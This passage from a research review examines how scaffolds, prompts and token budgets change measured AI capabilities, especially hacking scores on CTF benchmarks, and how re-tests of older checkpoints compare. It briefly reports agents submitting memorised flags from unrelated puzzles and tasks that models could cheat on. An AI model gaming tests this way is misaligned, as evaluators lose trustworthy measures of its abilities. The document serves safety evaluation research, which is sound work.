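| Basic | None | 1 | 26 (31%) |
| Basic | None | 10 | 43 (51%) |
| Improved | GPT-4o | 5 | 79 (93%) |
| Improved | o1-preview | 5 | 81 (95%) |

The first three rows are the useful ones because they all use GPT-4o. Increasing the attempts per task from one to ten solved 17 more tasks. The improved agent then solved another 36 with only five attempts per task. It could take up to 30 turns per attempt instead of 10, so the maximum number of commands per task rose from 100 to 150, which seems too small an increase to explain the gain.

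The basic agent showed the model only its last five commands and the first 500 characters of each output. Models often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. Turtayev and colleagues let the model see its full history and up to 3,500 characters of each output, and they installed software the model had tried to use. They also turned on structured output, an OpenAI feature that makes a model's replies follow a fixed format.

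They credit ReAct more than any other change. In this prompting method, the model writes down a thought before each action. With ReAct, GPT-4o often solved a task in one or two turns. The final agent also wrote a plan once, before its twelfth turn. Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several possible next steps and keeps the most promising, did no better on the remaining tasks.

To see which parts mattered, Turtayev and colleagues changed one feature of the final agent at a time.

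| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o plans instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra software | 78 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No structured output | 73 |
| GPT-4o mini replaces GPT-4o for thoughts and actions | 71 |

Most of these differences are only two to four tasks and could easily be due to chance. Structured output had the largest effect of the scaffold features tested, which suggests that some failures came from badly formatted commands. But every version in this table kept ReAct and the longer history, so the experiment did not measure the effect of those two changes, which may account for much of the gain.

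With the basic agent and one attempt, gpt-4-0613 solved 40 tasks and GPT-4o solved 26, even though GPT-4o is the newer model. An evaluator who had stopped there might have concluded that GPT-4o was worse at hacking. Palisade did not publish a score for gpt-4-0613 with the improved agent, so it is unclear whether that checkpoint would have gained as much. Outsiders can probably no longer find out, given the checkpoint's October 2026 shutdown date.

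The puzzles cover a narrow range of skills. Only one of the 85 involves exploiting a flaw in a compiled program, the kind of task Naptime was built for. The 93% score therefore shows that GPT-4o could solve most high-school puzzles in areas such as cryptography and file forensics, but it shows much less about whether the model could attack a real system.

### How new the methods were

Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report that Palisade reached the GPT-4o-only result after five weeks of work. Nearly everything it used was available when OpenAI released the checkpoint in August 2024:

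| Method | When it became available |
|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | In print by 2021 |
| ReAct | October 2022 |
| Tree of Thoughts (no extra gain) | May 2023 |
| Structured output | August 2024, together with the checkpoint |
| Planning by o1-preview | September 2024 |

Planning by o1-preview is the only method in the list that became available after the model's release, and replacing it with GPT-4o reduced the number of tasks solved by two. The combination of methods was new, but the rise from 26 to 79 came from methods that were available at release, so the basic test under-elicited the model.

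Naptime is harder to date. Glazunov and Brand had been developing it since mid-2023, before the first GPT-4 Turbo snapshot came out in November, but first described it publicly in June 2024. Its components were much older. Security researchers have long used debuggers and scripts, and Glazunov and Brand cite work from 2021 and 2022 on letting models reason before they answer. An outside evaluator with some expertise in finding software flaws could have built something similar in early 2024 without any new discovery.

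### Whether GPT-4o had seen the answers

PicoCTF's puzzles are public, and Turtayev and colleagues grew suspicious of their own results. An agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes submitted flags from unrelated tasks when it got stuck. In another case, an agent used a web address from a different puzzle and returned that puzzle's flag.

Turtayev and colleagues checked for memorised flags by telling the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks. It got nine right. Seven took only one or two turns, which they took as a sign that these tasks were easy, though the agent could also submit a memorised flag quickly. They considered the check inconclusive and thought the training data probably included part of the benchmark.

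Without all nine tasks, GPT-4o would still score at least 70 of 76 (92%) with the improved agent. The model may still have learned the methods, if not the flags, from solutions that players posted online. But as with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench, memorised answers could explain the gain only if the improved agent was much better at getting the model to recall them. In that case, the improved agent would raise GPT-4o's score less on new puzzles than on these.

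### Paying outsiders to find the best scaffold

Palisade next tried having many teams do the elicitation at once. Petrov and Volkov ran AI tracks in two CTF contests in March 2025 and offered $7,500 in prizes, an approach they call an elicitation bounty. One team's test depends on its own ideas about how to use a model, so a contest makes it less likely that every team overlooks the same effective method.

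The first contest, AI vs. Humans, had 20 cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges. Petrov and Volkov had chosen the difficulty so that Palisade's agent from the InterCode-CTF work would solve about half. It solved 14, and four of the other six agents solved 19. The best agent came 20th out of 403 registered teams, in the top 5%. Only 158 of those teams solved at least one challenge, and among them 20th place is in the top 13%.

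The amount of work behind an agent did not predict its score. CAI, the highest-placed agent, solved 19 challenges after its team had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold. Another entrant spent 17 hours adapting EnIGMA and Claude Code and solved the same number, as did Palisade with an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code and a prompt for CTFs. The challenges may have been too easy for more work to raise the score.

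Cyber Apocalypse, the second contest, was larger and harder. CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th out of 8,129 teams, roughly the top 10%, or the top 21% among teams that solved at least one. Palisade's Claude Code agent solved five. About two-thirds of the challenges required contact with an outside machine, which Palisade had not designed its scaffold to handle. An evaluator who had only the Claude Code agent's score would have badly underestimated what AI agents could do in the contest.

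The bounties show that a small prize can attract strong entries, but they do not measure an elicitation gap, because teams chose their own models and nobody ran the same checkpoint with a standard scaffold for comparison. The group of entrants was also small. Palisade invited nine startups that specialise in AI hacking and none accepted, although the makers of CAI got in touch on their own. A bounty limited to one old checkpoint would be a more direct way to look for abilities that earlier tests missed.

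### The claim in the International AI Safety Report

This evidence has reached policymakers. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, produced by over 100 experts with nominees from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that third parties have "reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater cyber capabilities" in some models than pre-deployment testing had measured. They cite Palisade's InterCode-CTF paper and a blog post by XBOW, which sells automated security testing.

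Palisade's paper, by Turtayev and colleagues, supports the claim only indirectly. It shows that a better scaffold revealed much more ability in GPT-4o than a basic one did. But Palisade ran the basic test itself, on a public benchmark, and OpenAI had not used that test to decide whether to release the model. Palisade contrasts its result with OpenAI's report on GPT-4o's safety testing but did not repeat any of the tests in that report.

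The XBOW post is weaker evidence. In *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (2025), de Moor and Ziegler note that OpenAI had found GPT-5 about as good as the earlier o3 at CTF challenges, and unable to complete any simulated network attack unaided. In XBOW's scaffold, GPT-5 passed 79% of an internal benchmark, compared with 55% for a mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. Because only the model changed, this comparison measures how much better GPT-5 is than XBOW's previous models, not how much the scaffold adds to GPT-5. XBOW also has a commercial interest in the result.

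De Moor and Ziegler say they do not dispute OpenAI's assessment, and they quote OpenAI's warning that its results were probably lower bounds. But their post gives some reason to think that OpenAI's tests missed a real difference between models, since the two had found o3 of little use in the same scaffold.

Later contest results also suggest that GPT-5 was a capable hacker, even without an elaborate scaffold. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered the model in three contests by pasting challenges into ChatGPT with a short prompt or by using OpenAI's Codex. In one of the year's hardest contests, it came 25th among the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge. The organisers had written the challenges for the event, so GPT-5 could not have memorised them. It had a little human help, because ChatGPT's first solutions were sometimes wrong and it corrected them after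 a person gave it the error message.

Direct support for the claim in the *International AI Safety Report* would require testing a checkpoint on the developer's own pre-deployment tasks with a better scaffold, and none of these teams did that. The same-checkpoint results for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o make it plausible that such a re-test would find more ability, at least for models of that generation.

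## Experiments that fix the weights and vary the scaffold

Most of the evidence so far comes from teams that wanted a high score and changed several things at once. A few researchers have instead measured what the scaffold adds by running the same model in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Their results range from no measurable gain to a gain of more than 30 points. Much of the variation depends on which model they tested and how good the first scaffold was.

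### METR's year of work on GPT-4

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. Its evaluation protocol recommends a safety margin for abilities that a developer, or someone who stole the weights, might elicit after a test, and METR wanted a rough idea of how large those gains could be.

METR used three GPT-4 checkpoints. The first, gpt-4-base, had only been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI had also post-trained the other two, gpt-4-0314 (the original release) and gpt-4-0613 (the June 2023 update), to follow instructions and use tools. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably came from a different base model.

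METR built four scaffolds, which roughly follow the progress of its own work over the previous year:

- **Basic** has a short prompt and lets the model run Bash and Python commands.
- **Chat** uses OpenAI's chat format and its built-in way of calling tools.
- **All tools** adds web browsing, file editing, image viewing and tools for structured reasoning.
- **All tools + RM** generates eight possible actions at every step and takes the one that a reward model rates highest. METR trained this reward model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

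The 195 tasks came from 12 families, such as repairing faulty servers, cloning a simple web game and answering hard science questions with a browser. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the total weight, while hacking made up only 2%. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents. Each run had a budget of 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Success rates had levelled off by that point, so a larger budget would probably not have helped these agents much.

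| Checkpoint | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-base | Basic, with a demonstration in the prompt | 5 ± 2% |
| gpt-4-0613 | Basic | 30 ± 6% |
| gpt-4-0613 | All tools + RM | 38 ± 6% |

The rise from 5% to 30% came from OpenAI's post-training, which changed the weights, so it doesn't show how much a better scaffold could improve either checkpoint's score. The rise from 30% to 38% resembles a re-test, because gpt-4-0613 chose the actions in both cases. However, the scaffold wasn't all that changed, since the added reward model was a fine-tuned copy of the model it rated.

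The eight-point gain was not statistically significant. If the two error bars were independent, the margin on the difference would be √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points, so the true gain could be from zero to about 16 points. The real range may be narrower because both agents attempted the same tasks. The result is therefore consistent with a modest gain, but not with one as large as CodeR's on SWE-bench Lite.

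METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's ability dramatically once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent. METR still expected substantial room for improvement and listed reasons its estimates might be too high or too low.

These estimates might be too high because METR chose tasks of a difficulty that would show differences between its agents. It included some task families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in them. METR also spent only a day or two writing prompts for gpt-4-base, so the 5% probably understates what that checkpoint could do. Understating it would inflate the estimated effect of post-training but not that of the scaffolds.

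They might be too low for several reasons:

- The tasks were mostly harmless ones, which OpenAI had more reason to train for. Dangerous tasks might leave more room for easy gains.
- METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's API, which offered a single training method. Full access to the weights might have allowed much better results.
- METR did not try some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the acting model on human demonstrations.
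- It put more work into its GPT-4 agents than its GPT-3.5 Turbo agents. This may have exaggerated the gap between the two models, which METR used as a yardstick for the other gains.

CodeR and Palisade's improved agent raised the performance of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o far more than METR's scaffolds raised that of gpt-4-0613. One likely reason is that METR's basic scaffold was already decent, with a working shell and a generous budget, whereas Palisade's basic agent showed the model only its last five commands. METR's scaffolds also had to work on 12 kinds of task, while CodeR's plans were for fixing bugs.

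The measured gain depends heavily on the starting scaffold. METR also ran GPT-4-era versions of two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a ReAct agent built with the LangChain library, and both did noticeably worse than its basic scaffold with the same model. An evaluator who had started with AutoGPT and later switched to the basic scaffold would have measured a larger gain, even though the basic scaffold is just a short prompt and two tools.

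### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a similar comparison on much newer models. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

The first scaffold was ReAct, the think-then-act method that Palisade used. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model serves as planner, actor, and a rater that judges the answer and can send it back. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Each of five models attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) three times in each scaffold, with reasoning mode off.

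These are the Level 2 scores. An unexpected error code from Anthropic's API ended 314 of the Claude runs across both levels, all in the second and third scaffolds. The main figures count those runs as failures, and the figures in brackets exclude them.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
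| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

In Starace's main result, the choice of scaffold moved Opus 4.7's score by 28 points. That figure excludes runs lost to an error and is accurate only if those runs would have succeeded about as often as the rest. The error occurred when a model fetched web pages, so the lost runs may have involved harder questions. If they are counted as failures, the gap is 14 points. The true figure is probably between the two.

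The ReAct agent also had different tools. It had to operate a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The gap is still a scaffold effect, but the planning and rating may not have caused it. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, Opus 4.7's scores differed by only about four points, or one point excluding the lost runs.

Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. On Level 1, excluding the lost runs, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. Opus may have had little room to improve on the easy questions, or a poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard. Starace's data fit both explanations.

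A second prediction, that planning ahead would help most on questions with attached documents, also failed. It held for only one of the ten combinations of model and level, and that result disappeared when Starace left out the lost runs. But the test was weak because there were only 16 such questions.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Starace's three scaffolds cover one benchmark. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which describes the HAL leaderboard mentioned earlier, reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. HAL runs some models both in a scaffold written for a particular benchmark and in a general-purpose one.

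The specialised scaffolds usually scored higher than the generalist one. CORE-Agent beat it in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. SWE-agent beat it in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Some of the gaps are large. Zhang and colleagues cite HAL scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist scaffold. For GPT-5, the scores were 46% and 12%.

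A higher reasoning setting raised scores much less reliably. In 21 of 36 comparisons, it left accuracy the same or lowered it.

Keeping the weights fixed also took some care. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers changed the weights behind a model's name without notice, and that companies reselling access could serve differently compressed versions of a model under one name.

In *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used a later version of the HAL data, with 18 models, to test whether scaffolds or models explain more of the variation in scores. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's identity did.

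This doesn't mean that the scaffold generally matters more than the model. Better models tend to cost more, so controlling for cost removes part of the difference between models. Most of the scaffolds also appear on just one benchmark, so the analysis can fit a specialised scaffold's effect to that benchmark, while it estimates a single effect for each model across all benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues call the work a first pass, and Claude Opus carried out the data analysis under their guidance.

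Dan and colleagues got the opposite ranking on their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, where the model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run succeeded and the scaffold explained 0.3%. The task explained 32%, and most of the rest was variation from run to run. All three of their scaffolds were competent coding tools, whereas HAL's generalist scaffold does badly on several benchmarks. The share that scaffolds explain depends on which scaffolds and models are in the sample, so neither study's figure applies to scaffolds in general.

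In HAL's data, changing the scaffold can also lower a model's score. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, a specialised scaffold made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. But on GAIA, switching from the generalist scaffold to Open Deep Research helped some models and hurt others. Two models picked at random had only about a 58% chance of staying in the same order in the rankings.

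### When a scaffold suits one model and not another

The effect of the scaffold depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. CORE-Bench Hard provides one of the clearest examples. HAL's team had tested Claude models in CORE-Agent, its own scaffold for the benchmark. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then reported much better results for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The team confirmed his results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) and compared three other models.

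| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 51% | 42% | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 42% | 78% | +36 |

An evaluator who had tested Opus 4.1 only in CORE-Agent might have estimated its Claude Code score by adding the 36 points that Opus 4.5 gained from the switch, which would give 87%. Opus 4.1 actually scored 42% in Claude Code, a drop of 9 points. The interaction is the difference between the two changes, 36 − (−9), or 45 points.

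The benchmark has only 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's drop amounts to four tasks and could be chance. But chance is very unlikely to explain why it gained so much less than Opus 4.5. (The 95% that HAL's team later announced for Opus 4.5 includes corrections to the grading, so the last 17 points have nothing to do with the scaffold.)

HAL's team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Either explanation would make it risky to assume that an older model would gain as much as a newer one from the same change of scaffold. The older model would lack any training the developer gave the newer one for that scaffold, and a weaker model may still need instructions that were left out because stronger models don't need them. However, age alone doesn't determine the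 gain, since Sonnet 4 is older than Opus 4.1 and gained 14 points.

Starace's results show the same thing, and the cause is clearer because the second and third scaffolds had identical tools. On Level 2, switching from Planner-Actor-Rater to planner-then-executor raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 11 points and lowered Haiku 4.5's by 20. Across all the models and scaffolds, the interaction between model and scaffold was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Naptime had also helped GPT-4 Turbo much more than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

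A scaffold's value can also depend on the task. Palisade credited ReAct with much of GPT-4o's improvement on hacking puzzles. But in the small τ-bench experiment described earlier, GPT-4o got its low score with ReAct and its high score with a scaffold that just let it call tools. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that ReAct was the worst of the four scaffolds for all three models tested.

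Adding more tasks does not solve the problem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* uses HAL's data to estimate how reliably a benchmark ranks models when the scaffold could have been different. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability can rise only as far as

V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction) / s)

where V(model) is the variance between models' average abilities, V(interaction) is the variance that comes from particular pairings of model and scaffold, and s is the number of scaffolds. If V(interaction) is half of V(model) and each model runs in two scaffolds, the limit is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Only more scaffolds can raise it. For the benchmarks in HAL, unlimited tasks would have improved the reliability by at most about 0.1.

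To find the most a model can do, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running it in several scaffolds and taking the best score. The same advice applies to an old checkpoint, which needs its own runs in the new scaffolds.

### Gains over a good starting scaffold

Claude Code's 36-point gain with Opus 4.5 partly reflects how poorly CORE-Agent suited that model. HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists an even lower score, 33%, in the generalist scaffold. Claude Code produced no measurable gain over a better baseline.

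METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these two commercial scaffolds with the general-purpose ones that METR normally uses. Like AISI, METR measured each model's time horizon. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a scaffold that generates several possible actions and has the model rate them.

METR repeatedly resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Codex may have been slightly worse. METR had wondered whether Claude Code needed more tokens, but raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed Opus 4.5's time horizon.

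METR was not very surprised, because people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, and its tests involve no user. GPT-5 sometimes finished a run in Codex by offering to do more work, though no user was there to reply. METR also thought its versions of the two scaffolds were still rough and that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might bring moderate gains. Its preliminary results again suggest that the better scaffold depends on the model, with Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

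Dan and colleagues found that scaffolds with similar scores can differ in how many tokens they use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, and its two scores were within two points of each other. A re-test with a tight token limit could therefore favour the scaffold that uses fewer tokens, even if both would reach about the same score without a limit.

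Modern models can still gain a lot from simple changes on tasks where they tend to stop too soon. In a 2026 case study, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make another model produce poems a hidden judge would like, using a limited budget of the judge's ratings. A better prompt and scaffold together roughly doubled its score at every budget. The prompt included a statement that near-perfect scores were possible and advice to keep looking for different ideas. Whenever the agent submitted an answer, the scaffold replaced the agent with a fresh copy that had the previous agent's notes.

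Cruder ways of making the agent continue worked less well. When the scaffold just told the agent to work harder, the agent wrote in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, and on average it left more than half of its ratings unused. When the scaffold did not let the agent finish until it had used 95% of its ratings, the agent wasted many by retesting the same prompts.

Part of the gain came from telling the model that high scores were possible, which the experimenters already knew. An evaluator looking for an unknown dangerous ability could tell a model the same thing, but wouldn't know whether it was true.

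### No record of progress over time

These experiments show that scaffolds can make a large difference, but the 2026 ones don't show that later scaffolds are better than earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues concede that HAL has too little data over time to show how scaffolds have improved or how much further they could go. In one of HAL's largest gaps, SWE-agent, which dates from 2024, beat the generalist scaffold that HAL's team built afterwards.

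Measuring progress would take at least four sets of runs, with an old and a new checkpoint each tested in an old and a new scaffold. The old checkpoint's gain from the new scaffold would show what later methods add to it. The difference between the two checkpoints' gains would show how far off an estimate for the old checkpoint could be if it were based on the new one.

METR's 2024 study comes closest, because it covers about a year of scaffold development on a single checkpoint, gpt-4-0613. But the series ends before most of the scaffolds described here existed, and outsiders can probably no longer extend it.

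## Re-tests in which older models gained little or scored lower

An old checkpoint's score doesn't always rise when evaluators re-test it with later methods. In January 2026 METR re-tested some of its older models with more tasks and new software, and two GPT-4 checkpoints scored much lower than before, though most of the drop probably comes from the change of tasks. AISI reported in March and July that larger token budgets had helped newer models more than older ones, but the "older" models were often only months older than the newest.

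### GPT-4 in Time Horizon 1.1

METR introduced its version of the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This version usually uses a 50% chance of success instead of AISI's 80%. To calculate it, METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of its tasks, most of which are in software, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time.

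For Time Horizon 1.1, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. It also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had an original estimate. These are some of the results, in minutes:

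| Model | Original estimate | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 snapshot) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The GPT-4 Turbo checkpoint's time horizon fell by more than half when METR re-tested it, but METR had changed the tasks as well as the software. The same checkpoint's score on SWE-bench Lite rose from 2.7% to 28.3%.

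METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. The evidence is especially good for the March 2023 snapshot. OpenAI was about to retire gpt-4-32k-0314, a version with a longer context, so METR ran the new tasks on it before moving from Vivaria to Inspect. The move therefore cannot have caused the 35% fall.

GPT-4 Turbo's estimated time horizon fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the range of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes that METR had originally considered plausible. METR (2026) later wrote that the choice of tasks often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The estimate fell by a factor of 2.4, which is large given that 155 of the 228 tasks were already in the old set, some in revised form. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which would also fit the rise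 in the newer models' estimates.

The January figures also contain a mistake, which METR corrected on March 3. Its curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's fitting method penalised large values of β, which made the curves too shallow. This tended to lower the estimates for weak models and raise them for strong ones. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The original estimates had the same mistake, so it probably explains little of the fall for GPT-4.

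### The same tasks in old and new software

METR also ran five models on the original tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. This is a much better test of whether the software mattered. The time horizons are again in minutes.

| Model | Vivaria (old) | Inspect (new) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

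GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models, lost about a third of its time horizon. When METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and the other three showed no significant difference. METR concluded that both were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, but could not say why they did better in Vivaria.

Factors other than age could explain the effect. GPT-4o and o3 are also the only OpenAI models in the comparison, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out before o3 but showed no drop. The effect may also depend on the tasks. When METR repeated the comparison on the new task set, GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, while o3's was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

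The comparison shows that newer evaluation software can lower a checkpoint's score, but it is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o could do with the best later methods, because METR did not adopt Inspect to get higher scores out of old models. One possible reason for the drop is that tuning was lost. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff normally try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures before the main test. Starace notes that METR's original time horizon study used two to three weeks of an engineer's time to tune scaffolds for two models and less for the rest. If evaluators move a model to new software without repeating this work, they may lose some of the benefit of the earlier elicitation.

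### The 19 models METR did not re-test

METR gives three reasons for leaving models out but doesn't say how many models each one applies to. Some were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed significant changes to the part of the scaffold that handles tool calls. The rest were far behind the leading models when they came out, so new estimates were unlikely to change the trend METR wanted to measure.

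METR's long-run trend therefore combines original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models. This exercise doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 would have gained from a modern scaffold adapted to it. The re-tested models are mostly those that were easy to run, so they are not a fair sample of old checkpoints.

Once a developer retires a model, outsiders can't close the gap unless the developer restores access. METR finished its runs of gpt-4-32k-0314 before the shutdown OpenAI had scheduled for June 6, 2025. Four days after that date, a user reported in the forum thread *Open AI model gpt-4-32k-0314 can not be accessed* that the API no longer recognised the model. METR also had to run o1-preview in Vivaria before OpenAI shut the model down on July 28, 2025, about ten months after releasing it.

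The comparison between Vivaria and Inspect will also soon be hard to repeat. OpenAI plans to shut down o3 on December 11, 2026, and it warns that preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice. When OpenAI retired codex-mini-latest in February 2026, it also stopped supporting a shell tool that worked only with that model.

### Larger token budgets for hacking tasks

AISI's work on inference budgets tests a later method more directly, because it measures how much a model gains when an evaluator lets it work for longer. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular each ran part of their private hacking tests on models from November 2025 or earlier. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the history of long runs.

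About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Older and newer models both improved substantially with larger budgets, but the newer ones kept improving for longer as the budget grew. Runs cost about $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60.

AISI followed this up in July by comparing time horizons at different token budgets. It had previously estimated progress on its hacking tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. When it allowed 50 million, the trend among models from the past year was about 60% steeper. For frontier models, the larger budget raised the estimated 80% time horizon from about two hours to 14. Applying that sevenfold gain to an older model would probably overestimate what the model could do.

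Part of the reason may be that older models can solve only shorter tasks, which need fewer tokens. For each task in its own hacking tests and METR's software tests, AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens. These runs used thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute and millions on tasks that take an hour. A model with a time horizon of a few minutes will therefore finish most of the tasks it can solve long before using 50 million tokens. If its score then stops rising, the token budget probably wasn't what limited it, though a different scaffold might still help.

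Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an older checkpoint can't do a task just because its successor failed.

### Old and new models under the same rules

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues behind the July report, examines in more detail how the gains changed between generations. Its main experiment tested three Claude models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three GPT models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) in the same ReAct-style scaffold with the same token limits.

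The five benchmarks were TerminalBench (work on a command line), SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects). Each model did ten runs of every task. In five runs, the scaffold provided feedback on whether each submitted answer was right or how many points it had earned, and in the other five it provided none. McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's existing results for ten models on 71 hacking exercises and for five models on The Last Ones, the simulated company attack mentioned earlier.

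The rank correlation measures how closely each result followed the models' release dates by comparing every pair of models. It is +1 if the newer model always has the higher value and −1 if it always has the lower one. Six models make 15 pairs, so a correlation of 0.87 means the newer model had the higher value in 14 of them.

| Benchmark | Correlation of release date with score at the largest budget | Correlation of release date with gain per tenfold increase in tokens |
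|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| TerminalBench | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| FrontierMath | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| HealthBench | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The newer models clearly gained more from extra tokens than the older ones in hacking, and probably did on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, but there was little sign of this on the other three benchmarks. The claim that newer models make better use of large budgets is well supported for some kinds of work, but not as a general rule.

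The individual curves are also mixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later models generally continued to improve. That test had only 12 problems, however, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving at a low level, while the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the attack. But all ten models, including o3 from April 2025, were still improving at 50 million tokens on the hacking exercises, and all six were still improving at 10 million on TerminalBench. The threshold for "still improving" was only one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so some of these gains may be small.

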